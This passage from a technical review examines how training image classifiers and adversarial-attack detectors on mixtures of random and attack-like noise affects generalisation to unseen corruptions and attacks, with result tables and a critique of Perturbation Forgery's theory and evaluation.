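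Jang and colleagues also found that training on Gaussian noise didn't help with phase-scrambled noise, or vice versa. Phase-scrambled noise has the same balance of coarse and fine detail as a natural image. A single classifier trained on both noises became robust to both. The mixture also helped with corruptions that weren't in it. Training on phase-scrambled noise alone improved accuracy on high-pass filtered images but reduced it on blurred ones, while training on both noises kept the improvement without the reduction.

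### Random noise of many shapes

Siedel and colleagues made a mixture from a family of random noises that share one formula. The size of a perturbation δ is its p-norm,

‖δ‖_p = ( |δ₁|^p + … + |δ_n|^p )^(1/p),

and the program draws δ at random from all perturbations no larger than ε. In an image with many pixels, the changes to individual pixels then follow a distribution close to exp(−|t/s|^p), where s sets the scale. For p = 2 this is Gaussian noise. For p = 0.5, most pixels barely change and a few change a lot. As p grows, the noise approaches uniform noise, written L∞. The researchers treat p = 0 as a special case, in which a fraction ε of the pixel values become 0 or 1, much like salt-and-pepper noise.

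They compared classifiers trained on a single norm with classifiers trained on one of three mixtures. C1 contains nine norms from 0 to ∞, at ten strengths each. C2 has the same ten strengths but only the norms 0, 2 and ∞. C3 has all nine norms, at the five weakest strengths. The table gives error rates in percent for a DenseNet classifier on CIFAR-100. For single norms, it shows the stronger of the two settings they tried.

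| Training noise | Clean | 19 corruptions | The 15 that are not noise | Random p-norm noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 51.3 | 46.2 | 53.7 |
| L0 | 23.6 | 47.2 | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| L0.5 | 26.4 | 43.1 | 44.2 | 33.8 |
| L2 | 29.0 | 46.3 | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| L∞ | 28.9 | 47.7 | 47.0 | 37.4 |
| C1 | 27.5 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 29.7 |
| C2 | 26.0 | 39.3 | 41.8 | 28.4 |
| C3 | 24.6 | 40.3 | 41.7 | 29.9 |

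The last column is weak evidence about unseen noise, because C1 and C2 include noises from that test. The column for the 15 other corruptions is better evidence, because none of the mixtures contained blur, fog or compression. All three mixtures reduced the error on these 15 corruptions by more than four points, compared with two points for the best single norm. C3 did so with only 1.4 points of extra error on clean images.

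The benefit was much smaller on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and larger images. Averaged over three network designs, C2 and C3 reduced the error on corruptions other than noise by less than one point. The single norms in that comparison left the error unchanged or increased it slightly.

Siedel and colleagues offer an explanation for why three norms did as well as nine. They checked whether samples of one noise fall within the range of another, and found that similar norms, such as L1 and L2, mostly cover the same region, while L0 and L2 noise almost never fall in each other's regions. Adding L1 to a mixture that already contains L2 therefore adds little, but adding L0 covers a new region. A designer with room for only a few noise types should choose ones that cover different regions.

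Transfer between the norms followed the same pattern. Training on any norm except L0 helped against all the others except L0, and training on L0 helped mainly against L0 noise. Training on L0.5 or L1 gave better results on L∞ noise than training on L∞, which is a negative generalisation gap. This may be because L0.5 noise mixes large and small changes within each image.

The poor transfer to L0 noise seems to conflict with the large gains on impulse noise from Gaussian training. Noise strength may again explain the difference. The stronger L2 setting on CIFAR corresponds to a σ of no more than 0.045, about a tenth of Rusak and colleagues' best value, and noise this weak never produces changes as large as L0 noise does. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The mixtures also varied strength as well as type, so the variety of noise types may not account for all of their advantage.

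Siedel and colleagues also applied the mixtures on top of other image transformations, so each training image received both. On CIFAR-100, adding C2 to AugMix reduced the overall error from 37.9% to 34.5% but barely changed the error on corruptions other than noise. Adding C2 to TrivialAugment, another set of random transformations, raised the error on non-noise corruptions from 33.3% to 37.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, both additions reduced the error on non-noise corruptions by one to two points. Adding noise to a mixture that already works well on other corruptions can therefore increase the error on them.

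### Random and gradient-sign noise together

A natural mixture for training a detector would combine random noise, which imitates accidental damage, with gradient-sign noise, which imitates an attack. No published study appears to have trained a detector on both and then tested it on a third type.

The nearest experiment used random noise alone. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five classifiers to name clean images correctly and to disagree about the same images with uniform noise added. Their loss is

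J = cross-entropy on x + λ · average agreement on x + noise,

where the agreement between two classifiers is the dot product of their class probabilities. The system flags an image when the five disagree too much. The table gives its results on CIFAR-10, for attackers who had full access to the classifiers but didn't try to avoid detection.

| Test images | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean | 4.6% |
| Weak uniform noise | 39.2% |
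| FGSM | 99.8% |
| Iterated FGSM | 48.8% |
| DeepFool | 42.6% |
| CW | 68.1% |

The detector trained on random noise therefore generalized almost perfectly to one-step gradient-sign noise (FGSM) but only partly to the other attacks. The FGSM score is weaker evidence of generalization than it appears, because Bagnall and colleagues chose the training noise strength partly by how well it worked against FGSM. The detector also flagged harmless uniform noise almost as often as it flagged DeepFool attacks. A designer who wants harmless noise to pass would have to include it in the training mixture with the label 0.

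*Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) comes closer to combining the two by randomly varying the statistics of FGSM noise during training. Its detector had an AUROC of about 0.99 on two unseen gradient attacks, but the training mixture contained no independent random noise.

Gong and colleagues give a reason to combine random and gradient-sign (FGSM) noise within one image. They moved an image partly in the FGSM direction and partly in a random direction at right angles to it, and found points that a classifier trained on FGSM noise still misclassified. Adding the two noises to separate images would not produce such points. They tested a classifier, so it is unknown whether a detector would miss the same points.

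Other fields already test models on error types left out of training, which is the test missing here. *PAIR* (2026) trained a scoring model to recognise faulty records of AI agents' actions, and leaving out one of four error types reduced AUROC on that type by at most 0.025. Those errors have little in common with pixel noise. *Image Quality Assessment* (2026), which predicts how degraded an image looks, is a closer parallel. It left out each of 24 distortion types in turn, training on the other 23 and testing on the one left out. The model did considerably better when it could also use the undistorted original, which a detector in use doesn't have.

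## Generating training noise beyond a fixed list

The mixtures described so far contain only noises that a designer thought to include. A training program can also generate new noise as it runs. Rusak and colleagues did this for classifiers by searching for the model's weaknesses, and a method called Perturbation Forgery does it for detectors by randomly varying the noise of a known attack. Each method can generate only certain kinds of noise, which explains much of where it works.

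### A small network that learns pixel noise

In adversarial noise training, Rusak and colleagues train a classifier alongside a second, very small network called the generator. The generator takes in Gaussian noise z and outputs a noise pattern g(z), which the program adds to an image. Unlike FGSM, the generator never sees the image, so it has to learn a noise distribution that confuses the classifier on images in general. The training problem is

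min over θ, max over φ, of the average of loss( f_θ( clip(x + g_φ(z)) ), y ),

where θ stands for the classifier's weights, φ for the generator's weights and y for the object's label. Training adjusts the classifier to lower the loss and the generator to raise it.

Without a limit on noise strength, the generator could obscure every image with noise, so the program rescales each pattern to a fixed norm. On ImageNet this norm was 135, the average for Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 after clipping (it would be about 194 without clipping). The generator handles each pixel separately, so the noise is independent across pixels and has the same distribution at each one. With only 983 parameters, the generator mainly learns the shape of that distribution, such as whether many pixels change a little or a few change a lot.

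The program alternates between updating the generator and updating the classifier. Half of each batch is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from earlier versions of the generator, which the program saves at regular intervals. This replay keeps the classifier from forgetting noises it has learned to handle. A generator can get stuck on one kind of noise, so three times in every pass through the data, the program replaces it with a new one trained from scratch against the current classifier. Over the whole run, the generators converged to a variety of noise distributions.

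### Large gains on pixel noise, small gains elsewhere

The table gives the median norm of the noise needed to make each classifier misclassify an ImageNet image. For the last column, Rusak and colleagues trained new generators against each trained classifier.

| Classifier | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise training | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| Gaussian training, σ = 0.5 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 |
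| Adversarial noise training | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 |

Learned noise fooled the ordinary classifier at less than half the norm required for Gaussian noise. Adversarial noise training made the classifier about six times as resistant to learned noise and three and a half times as resistant to Gaussian noise.

The results on ImageNet-C are much less dramatic. The next table shows percentage accuracies averaged over five severities. It includes the classifier trained on Gaussian noise at five strengths from 0.08 to 0.38.

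| Test images | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian, five strengths | Adversarial noise training | The same without replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 75.7 |
| All 15 corruptions | 49.4 | 49.2 | 51.1 | 48.9 |
| The 12 that are not noise | 47.1 | 45.2 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 58 | 67 | 65 | 59 |
| Impulse noise | 57 | 64 | 64 | 57 |
| Contrast | 39 | 41 | 43 | 39 |
| Zoom blur | 42 | 37 | 40 | 40 |

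Compared with Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, the noise needed to fool the classifier nearly doubled, but accuracy on corruptions other than noise rose by only 0.6 points. This contrast is partly due to the different measures used. Even on Gaussian noise, accuracy rose only from 58% to 65%. When accuracy falls slowly as noise gets stronger, a gain of a few points can greatly increase the noise level at which the classifier gets half the images wrong. The five-strength classifier was slightly more accurate still on Gaussian noise, but Rusak and colleagues don't report how much noise it takes to fool it.

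The rest of the contrast reflects what the generator can produce. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has the same strength at every spatial frequency, whatever its distribution, except that it may also change the overall brightness. In the frequency account, every noise the generator can learn is therefore similar to Gaussian noise. Training on the worst of these noises improved coverage within that family but did little for blur or fog, which the generator can't produce.

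Even the 0.6-point gain is uncertain. When Rusak and colleagues tried generators with one to five layers, accuracy on the 12 corruptions ranged from 46.6% to 47.7%, and the published result used the best of the five. The largest generator reached 47.0%, slightly less than plain Gaussian training. On the corrupted digits of MNIST-C, adversarial noise training and Gaussian training tied at 92.4%.

The method still has a practical advantage because it combines the strengths of the two kinds of Gaussian training. It nearly matched the five-strength classifier on noise and slightly beat the single-strength classifier on other corruptions. A single generator produces one noise type at a time, and replay turns the sequence into a mixture. Without replay, accuracy on noise was almost the same as with Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, and accuracy on other corruptions was lower. Rusak and colleagues also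 trained a classifier on noise drawn at random from the learned distributions. It matched the full method over all 15 corruptions and came within 0.4 points on the 12 that are not noise. Both results suggest that variety matters more than always using the most harmful noise.

### Letting neighbouring pixels vary together

Rusak and colleagues also built a generator in which one layer combines blocks of 3 × 3 pixels, so nearby pixels can change together and form small flecks. Accuracy on snow, which looks similar, rose from 36% to 39%, but accuracy on defocus blur fell from 47% to 44%. Average accuracy over the 12 non-noise corruptions was 47.0%, lower than with the simpler generator. They also reduced the norm of the noise from 135 to 70 to make up for the generator's extra freedom, so weaker noise may account for some of the losses.

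AugMix, which combines transformations from a fixed list, reached 50.4% on the same 12 corruptions without learning any noise. The best result in the comparison, 50.6%, came from combining the 3 × 3 generator with stylised images, which are training images repainted in random artistic styles. For corruptions other than noise, adding a different kind of change to the training images helped more than searching harder for pixel noise to add.

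The learned noise also gave little protection against attacks that use the gradient for each image. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, the ordinary classifier got 18.1% of images right. Gaussian training raised this to 28.1% and adversarial noise training to 28.6%. Adversarial training, which trains on such attacks, reached 58.5%.

All these results concern classifiers. To use the method with a detector, a designer would train the generator to lower p, the detector's probability that the image is noisy. The fixed norm would be essential, because the easiest way to lower p is to add no noise. A generator that produces noise independently for each pixel would expose no weakness in the one-feature detector, because independent noise of a given norm adds about the same amount to that detector's average squared residual, whatever the noise's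 distribution. A generator that could correlate the noise at distant pixels would soon learn to produce smooth waves, which hardly change the residuals.

### Forging attack noise for a detector

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data via Perturbation Forgery*, start from the noise of one known attack and vary it at random. Their detector never trains on real attacked images. The procedure has six steps:

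1. Attack 1,000 images with FGSM and subtract the originals, which leaves 1,000 noise patterns.
2. Treat each pattern as a list of numbers, and calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ. The covariance matrix records how much the noise varies at each pixel and how strongly any two pixels vary together.
3. For each training batch i, shift both at random: μᵢ = μ + αᵢ·mᵢ and Σᵢ = Σ + βᵢ·Vᵢ. The entries of mᵢ and Vᵢ come from a standard normal distribution, αᵢ is uniform between −3 and 3, and βᵢ is uniform between 0 and 0.005.
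4. Draw new noise patterns from a Gaussian distribution with mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ.
5. Multiply each pattern by a mask and add the result to an image. Do this for half the images in the batch.
6. Train the detector with cross-entropy to distinguish the untouched images from the others.

The mask confines the noise to fine detail in the important parts of the picture. One network finds the objects that stand out, and Grad-CAM finds the regions that a classifier relied on. Within the regions that either one selects, the mask keeps only the pixels where the Sobel operator, a simple edge filter, responds strongly.

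A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values, so its covariance matrix would have nearly 39 billion entries. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* therefore uses noise tiles of 32 × 32 pixels and joins them to fill a larger image, according to the supplement to the published version. A 256 × 256 image takes 64 tiles, and the noise can't contain any pattern larger than a tile.

### Results on unseen attacks

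Wang and colleagues tested the detector on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They used eight attacks that rely on the classifier's gradient or other search methods, including PGD, AutoAttack and three variants of iterated FGSM. The attacks had full access to the classifier but did not account for the detector. The detector's AUROC was between 0.986 and 0.994, although it had trained only on imitations of FGSM noise.

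EPS-AD, a detector that uses a diffusion model, did slightly better than the new detector on six of the eight attacks. But it took 397 seconds to check 100 images, while the new detector took 4.85 seconds. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 1%, the new detector missed between 1.3% and 2.4% of images from nine gradient-based attacks.

These results are strong, but Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison with the same network trained directly on FGSM images, so it's unclear how much the forged noise contributes. Some detectors generalize well to gradient attacks without forged noise, such as the one in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, which was trained on FGSM images alone.

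The five attacks made with generative models are a harder test. They concentrate their changes in detailed and eye-catching parts of the image and leave smooth backgrounds mostly unchanged. The table gives AUROC on ImageNet100. SPAD is an earlier detector by some of the same researchers.

| Attack | Made with | Perturbation Forgery | Without the Sobel step | SPAD | EPS-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
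| CDA | GAN | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.939 | 0.967 |
| TTP | GAN | 0.968 | 0.724 | 0.906 | 0.700 |
| M3D | GAN | 0.936 | 0.698 | 0.898 | 0.727 |
| Diff-Attack | Diffusion model | 0.922 | 0.523 | 0.886 | 0.470 |
| Diff-PGD | Diffusion model | 0.922 | 0.555 | 0.888 | 0.151 |

Perturbation Forgery had the highest AUROC on all five. EPS-AD's AUROC of 0.151 on Diff-PGD means it usually rated the attacked images as cleaner than the real ones. It uses a diffusion model to score images, so images that have passed through such a model may score as unusually natural.

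A detector with an AUROC of 0.922 would still miss about 52% of attacked images at a 2% false positive rate, if the scores of clean and attacked images were normally distributed with equal spread. This estimate may be too high, since the same calculation for iterated FGSM on CIFAR-10 gives a miss rate of about 7% at a 1% false positive rate, while the measured miss rate was 2%.

Wang and colleagues also tested attacks on face recognition. AUROC was 0.9999 on three physical attacks, which use stickers, glasses and masks, and 0.922 on AMT-GAN, which transfers make-up from one face to another.

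### How unseen the generative attacks were

Removing the Sobel step lowered AUROC on Diff-Attack from 0.922 to 0.523, which is close to chance. The program still generated FGSM-like noise and shifted it at random in every batch, but the noise filled whole regions instead of following their edges. Only detection of CDA, whose noise covers more of the image, was unaffected. Removing either of the other two parts of the mask lowered AUROC by at most 0.02, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the two parts selecting somewhat complementary regions.

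The random shifts therefore did not cover these attacks by themselves. The designers also had to supply the right information about where the noise would appear. Wang and colleagues observed that generative attacks concentrate on high-frequency areas, and they designed the mask "to mimic the style of generative-based attacks". The training data therefore included a central property of the attacks, although it contained none of the attacked images. Dai and colleagues count a perturbation as known if it helped to select the model, so by their standard these attacks were at most partly unseen.

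The tuning may have revealed more about the test attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* shows that two mask thresholds had a large effect on detecting M3D and Diff-PGD, both test attacks. It describes finding the best size for the random shifts by repeated experiments but doesn't name the attacks used in them. A better test of generalization would use an attack whose noise layout the mask doesn't imitate, such as one that changes only smooth areas.

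### What the theorem proves

Wang and colleagues claim that their detector generalizes to all types of attack. They support this with a theorem based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one noise distribution must be moved, on average, to turn it into another. They argue that all attack noises lie close together, inside a ball centred on the FGSM distribution. Enough random shifts of that distribution should therefore cover the ball, and a detector trained on all of them should recognize any attack.

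The proof in the supplement to *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* first compares each attack with zero noise. An attack limited to size ε is at most ε from zero noise, so any two attacks are at most 2ε apart. This is correct, but zero noise corresponds to a clean image, so the proof also places clean images within ε of every attack, a tighter bound than the 2ε between attacks. The ball of radius ε around zero noise contains clean images and harmless random noise as well as attacks, so being inside it can't identify an attack.

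The second part of the theorem concerns Gaussian noises with the same strength at every pixel and no correlation between pixels. For two such noises,

W² ≤ (difference in means)² + d·(difference in σ)²,

where d is the number of pixel values. The noises are close if their means and standard deviations are close, but the theorem assumes this closeness. Nothing in the proof shows that a new attack will have a mean and standard deviation close to those of FGSM.

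The random shifts don't cover the ball in practice either. A tile has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed direction. With a typical αᵢ of 1.5, the mean moves a distance of about 83. If the mean of an unseen attack is 50 away from that of FGSM, the shift usually increases the distance to about 97. More batches hardly help, because the number needed to land near a given point grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

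The results for noise strength also contradict the idea that distance determines what the detector can catch. The table gives the AUROC on PGD for the supplement's detectors, which were built from FGSM noise at ε = 2, ε = 4 or both, on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Images | Training strength | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.955 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
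| CIFAR-10 | 2 and 4 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet100 | 2 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet100 | 4 | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet100 | 2 and 4 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The detectors built at ε = 4 did worst at ε = 2 and almost perfectly at ε = 8. Whether the test noise is weaker or stronger than the training noise matters more than how far it is from it, because weaker noise is closer to clean images. The supplement instead attributes the poor result at ε = 2 to distance from the training noise, but 8 is twice as far from 4 as 2 is. AUROC also dropped at ε = 2, so moving the threshold would not fully make up for the loss.

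This also directly tests training a detector on mixed noise strengths. Adding ε = 2 to training at ε = 4 removed nearly all the loss on weak noise without clearly hurting performance elsewhere. Adding ε = 4 to training at ε = 2 helped only slightly, by up to 0.005 on the stronger attacks on ImageNet100. Results there varied by about 0.003 between repeated training runs, so that gain may be due to chance.

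### A Gaussian imitation of two-valued noise

FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, whereas a Gaussian distribution with the same variance produces changes of every size, about 32% of them larger than ε. The fitted noise keeps the average and correlations of FGSM noise but isn't concentrated at two values. FGSM is therefore a counterexample to the supplement's conclusion that the difference between clean and attacked images is Gaussian. The supplement bases that conclusion on the argument that clean images follow a Gaussian distribution and that attacked images must too because they look the same.

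The update to the covariance matrix can also produce a negative variance, which is impossible. Suppose two pixels always change by the same amount. The difference between them is always 0, so its variance is 0. Adding βᵢ·Vᵢ changes that variance by βᵢ times a combination of random numbers that is negative half the time. In the real method, the matrix is fitted to only 1,000 noise patterns in 3,072 dimensions, so it has zero variance in at least 2,073 directions. After the update, some combination of those directions is practically certain to have a negative variance. A covariance matrix must also be symmetric, and the printed Vᵢ isn't.

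*Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* doesn't describe a correction. The instructions for the public code (cc13qq, *PFD*) identify the script that extracts the distribution but don't explain how the program keeps the matrix valid. Some sampling software in effect replaces an invalid matrix with a valid one, so the method could work even though the formula does not, but the training noise would then differ from the noise the formula describes. Adding βᵢ·VᵢVᵢᵀ would be a simple correction because it never reduces a variance, although βᵢ would then need rescaling.

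These mistakes undermine the theory more than the detector. Wang and colleagues describe their method as heuristic, and a detector doesn't have to train on something close to every possible attack. It only needs features that respond to those attacks, just as the one-feature detector trained on Gaussian noise also catches uniform noise. Several experiments suggest that the exact form of the noise matters little:

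- Starting from any of six attacks instead of only FGSM gave an AUROC above 0.99 on all six.
- Replacing the Gaussian with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which describes directions, changed AUROC by less than 0.003.
- Changing the size of the random shifts had little effect on the detection of PGD.

The supplement suggests that the last result occurs because the noise covers the attacks well at any setting, provided there is enough data. Another possible explanation is that the shifts are unnecessary. The ablation study removes each part of the mask but not the shifts, so its results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

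The fitted covariance seems to matter. AUROC on PGD was only 0.83 with the smallest sample of FGSM patterns, but above 0.99 with larger samples. Apart from the random shifts, a small sample confines the generated noise to a few directions, and the detector may learn to recognise only those. The mean shift also has the useful side effect of adding the same pattern of random grain to all the forged noise in a batch, so the detector trains on FGSM-like correlations with varying amounts of grain.

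### New photographs and informed attackers

The detector worked on new attacks but failed on a different image dataset. When Wang and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on ImageNet100, AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.43 for all nine attacks, slightly worse than guessing. Training on both datasets restored AUROC to 0.99. So did training on ImageNet100 with noise statistics from CIFAR-10, which indicates that suitable clean images matter more than suitable noise statistics. In the supplement, Wang and colleagues list the failure across datasets as a limitation and attribute it to the difference in resolution.

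Wang and colleagues also tested attacks designed with knowledge of the detector. These attacks raise the equally weighted sum of the classifier's and detector's losses. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from more than 0.99 to between 0.90 and 0.92. They suggest that the detector resists the attacks because its training noise covers such a wide range.

The test is too limited to establish this. Wang and colleagues used only one balance between the two losses, whereas Metzen and colleagues varied it and found that their ordinary detector failed most badly at particular values. Wang and colleagues ran their iterative attacks for ten steps, and the AUROC values don't show how many of the images still fooled the classifier. An attack that evades the detector but no longer fools the classifier would be harmless.

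### Detectors from 2026

Later work suggests testing Perturbation Forgery next on CW and DeepFool, two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Its published tests include neither. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* tested both, using a detector that needs no attack noise for training. The detector measures how well an image matches ten descriptions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and compares the results with those from 200 clean images. Across four classifiers, its AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.998 on FGSM, PGD, iterated FGSM and AutoAttack, but only between 0.63 and 0.86 on CW and DeepFool.

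Results were even more uneven for a comparison method that estimates the noise in an image by using wavelets to separate fine detail from coarse structure. Its AUROC was 0.87 to 0.97 on PGD at ε = 8/255, but 0.50 to 0.51, about chance, on CW and DeepFool. A simple measurement of noise can therefore do well on many gradient attacks and be useless against others. Perturbation Forgery's high scores came at ε = 4/255, which is harder, but six of the eight attacks it was tested on limit the change to each pixel as PGD does, or are closely related to attacks that do.

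*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* attributes the low scores to the layout of the noise, because CW and DeepFool concentrate their changes along edges. The small size of these changes may also contribute. Perturbation Forgery might do well on both attacks if layout is the main reason, since its mask also puts the training noise on edges, but its weakness at ε = 2 suggests it would do poorly if size is the main reason. No independent test appears to have settled this. *Provable Adversarial Detection*, for example, compares its detector with six others, including EPS-AD, but not with Perturbation Forgery.

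Another line of research tests batches of images instead of training on noise. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *USAD* that binary detectors built for particular attacks or classifiers have limited value against unknown ones. Their method compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean images. One statistic measures how widely the classifier's internal features are spread. Another measures how those features respond to Gaussian noise, which is added at test time as a probe rather than as an example of an attack.

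To set the threshold, the program repeatedly shuffles the incoming and reference images together and records how large the difference becomes by chance. This limits the false alarm rate to a level chosen in advance, as long as clean incoming images come from the same distribution as the reference set. With batches of only ten images, the method detected nearly every attacked batch at ε = 4/255. But it can't identify which images in a batch are attacked, and a harmless change in the incoming images can also set off the alarm.

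## Measuring the gap on noise held out of training

Calculating the generalisation gap requires a specialist's score, which recent papers on attack detectors sometimes leave out. Even with that score, the gap can look smaller than it is if the held-out noise resembles the training noise or the measure doesn't reflect some of the errors.

### Three ways to divide the noises

A researcher with several noises can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each noise. This simulates training on every known noise and then encountering a new one. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to find a gap of at least 56 points for classifiers on pixel noise. The result depends heavily on which noises stay in the mixture. Leaving out PGD while keeping iterated FGSM would hardly test performance on new noise, because the two are so similar, so a strict test leaves out whole families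 of noise.

The opposite design trains on one noise and tests on all the others, as Metzen and colleagues did with their five attacks. Ten noises take ten training runs and yield 90 scores on unseen noise. The specialists' scores need no extra training runs, because each detector is the specialist for its own noise. The scores show where training on one noise carries over to another, but they probably understate how many noises a detector trained on a mixture would handle.

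Researchers can also train a single detector on every type of noise and test it on each type separately. *NeuroTrace* does this with six attacks on CIFAR-10. Its detector maps which parts of the classifier an image activates and how they connect, and a small network classifies the map. Accuracy was at least 99.75% on every attack. Because the detector had trained on all six, *NeuroTrace* calls the result "multi-attack robustness" and avoids the term "attack-agnostic".

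Combined with the all-but-one design, this test splits the gap into two parts:

specialist − all-but-one = (specialist − trained on all) + (trained on all − all-but-one).

The bracket containing the specialist measures the performance lost by sharing one model among many noises, and the other measures the performance lost by not training on the test noise. In Mu and Gilmer's experiment with digit classifiers, the gap on shifted digits was 11.7 points, of which 2.2 came from sharing and 9.5 from the missing noise.

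Training one detector on several attacks can also improve its accuracy on a single attack. In *NeuroTrace*, the detector trained only on FGSM was 96.75% accurate on FGSM, while the detector trained on all six attacks was 99.75% accurate. The FGSM-only detector had just 1,600 training examples, presumably far fewer than the other. A fair comparison would give the single-attack detector as much training data as the shared one.

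Four recent tests of attack detectors use variants of these designs.

| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | Specialist scores | Result on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FeatureLens* | One of four attacks | The other three | Yes | 86.2% to 99.6% accuracy |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | PGD | Four other attacks | Yes | AUROC of 0.901 to 0.998 |
| *NeuroTrace* | Three attacks with full access to the classifier, or three without | The other three | Yes, from a different test | 96.7% to 100% accuracy |
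| *Provable Adversarial Detection* | FGSM and PGD | Four other attacks | None for this test | 93.5% to 97.5% accuracy |

### Attacks that are new in name only

An attack with a new name may differ little from the training noise. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their PGD-trained detectors on three image datasets with three image encoders. The next table shows AUROC, in percent, averaged over all nine combinations.

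| Test attack | Specialist | PGD-trained detector | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 98.4 | 96.8 | 1.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 97.8 | 95.0 | 2.8 |
| CW | 98.1 | 94.5 | 3.7 |
| Flow | 99.6 | 92.8 | 6.8 |

The gap is smallest for AutoAttack, which includes improved versions of PGD, and for the closely related MI-FGSM. Flow, which bends the image, has the largest gap even though it is the easiest for specialists to detect. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gap on AutoAttack averaged only 0.4 points. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran a simpler 20-step version there, which may have been even closer to PGD.

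The mean gap over all 36 comparisons is 3.7 points. It would have been 2.2 points with only AutoAttack and MI-FGSM and 6.8 points with only Flow, so the average depends as much on the choice of attacks as on the detector.

Held-out attacks are often also similar to the training attacks in that they target the same classifier. *Provable Adversarial Detection* also tests a detector trained on attacks against ResNet-18 on attacks against a different network, FourierNet. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 98% across six attacks and was lowest on Square, which uses random search to change square blocks of pixels.

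The transformations used to train classifiers may resemble the test corruptions, as Mintun and colleagues found with Patch Gaussian and ImageNet-C. Perturbation Forgery deliberately uses a mask to give a detector's training noise a similar resemblance to the test noise.

Information about the test noise can also enter through the threshold. In the one-feature example, a lower threshold caught most of the weak noise on a larger image. A researcher who chose the threshold using that noise would not notice that the original threshold failed.

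Other settings can matter just as much. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* compares each image with its nearest neighbours among clean images, and changing the number of neighbours from 8 to 10 lowered its accuracy from 97.9% to 86.2%. Designers need to choose a setting this sensitive without looking at the held-out attacks.

It is sometimes unclear whether a detector saw an attack during training. *FeatureLens* reports 87% to 98% accuracy on a "new attack", images designed to make vision-language models produce forbidden answers. It describes using a pre-trained detector but also randomly splitting these images into training and test sets, so the detector may have trained on some of them.

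### AUROC and the fixed threshold

A deployed detector has to use one threshold for every noise, which AUROC doesn't account for. The results in *FeatureLens* show how much this can matter. Its detector reduces each image to 51 numbers, mostly statistics of frequencies and gradients, and passes them to a small classifier, which is either a support vector machine (SVM), a small neural network, or XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The attacks are FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of attacked ImageNet pictures. Each has 3,000 attacked and 3,000 clean images.

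Only 12 of the 16 train-test combinations in *FeatureLens* have no attack in common, although the paper describes all 16 that way. The other four use a combined test set that includes the training attack. The published averages include these four, but this may make little difference. For the neural network trained on CW, the average is 94.6% with the combined test set and 94.8% without it.

The table averages these results over the four training attacks and includes two older detectors tested the same way. AaD estimates how hard it would be to change the classifier's answer for an image, and HSGL compares which of the classifier's units are active.

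| Detector | Accuracy as specialist (%) | Accuracy on other tests (%) | AUROC as specialist (%) | AUROC on other tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureLens, SVM | 98.1 | 96.9 | 98.7 | 98.5 |
| FeatureLens, neural network | 99.5 | 94.2 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| FeatureLens, XGBoost | 99.7 | 95.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| AaD | 90.7 | 83.8 | 89.6 | 82.5 |
| HSGL | 98.5 | 84.9 | 99.0 | 84.4 |

As a specialist, HSGL was about as accurate as the SVM version of FeatureLens. On other attacks, its accuracy fell by about 14 points and its AUROC by about 15, so its features respond poorly to attacks it hasn't trained on, and a new threshold would not fully fix the problem. The neural-network version of FeatureLens fell by five points in accuracy but less than one in AUROC. It still ranked attacked images above clean ones, but many attacked images scored below its threshold.

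The clearest case is the neural network trained on CW and tested on DAmageNet. Its AUROC was 99.2%, 0.7 points below the specialist's 99.9%, but its accuracy was 86.2%, 13.5 points below the specialist's 99.6%. On CW, the detector was 99.5% accurate, so it flagged at most 1% of clean images. If the clean images in the DAmageNet test were similar, it must have missed about 27% of the attacked ones.

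Of the three versions, the SVM was the least accurate on the attack it was trained on but the most accurate on other attacks. *FeatureLens* names XGBoost as the best overall, which is true for AUROC but not for accuracy.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far report only AUROC for unseen attacks, but their results allow an estimate of the detection rate. If the scores of clean and attacked images are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 98.70% means the detector catches 93% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. The measured rate was also 93%. For a weaker version of the detector with an AUROC of 94.69%, the calculated and measured rates are both 74%.

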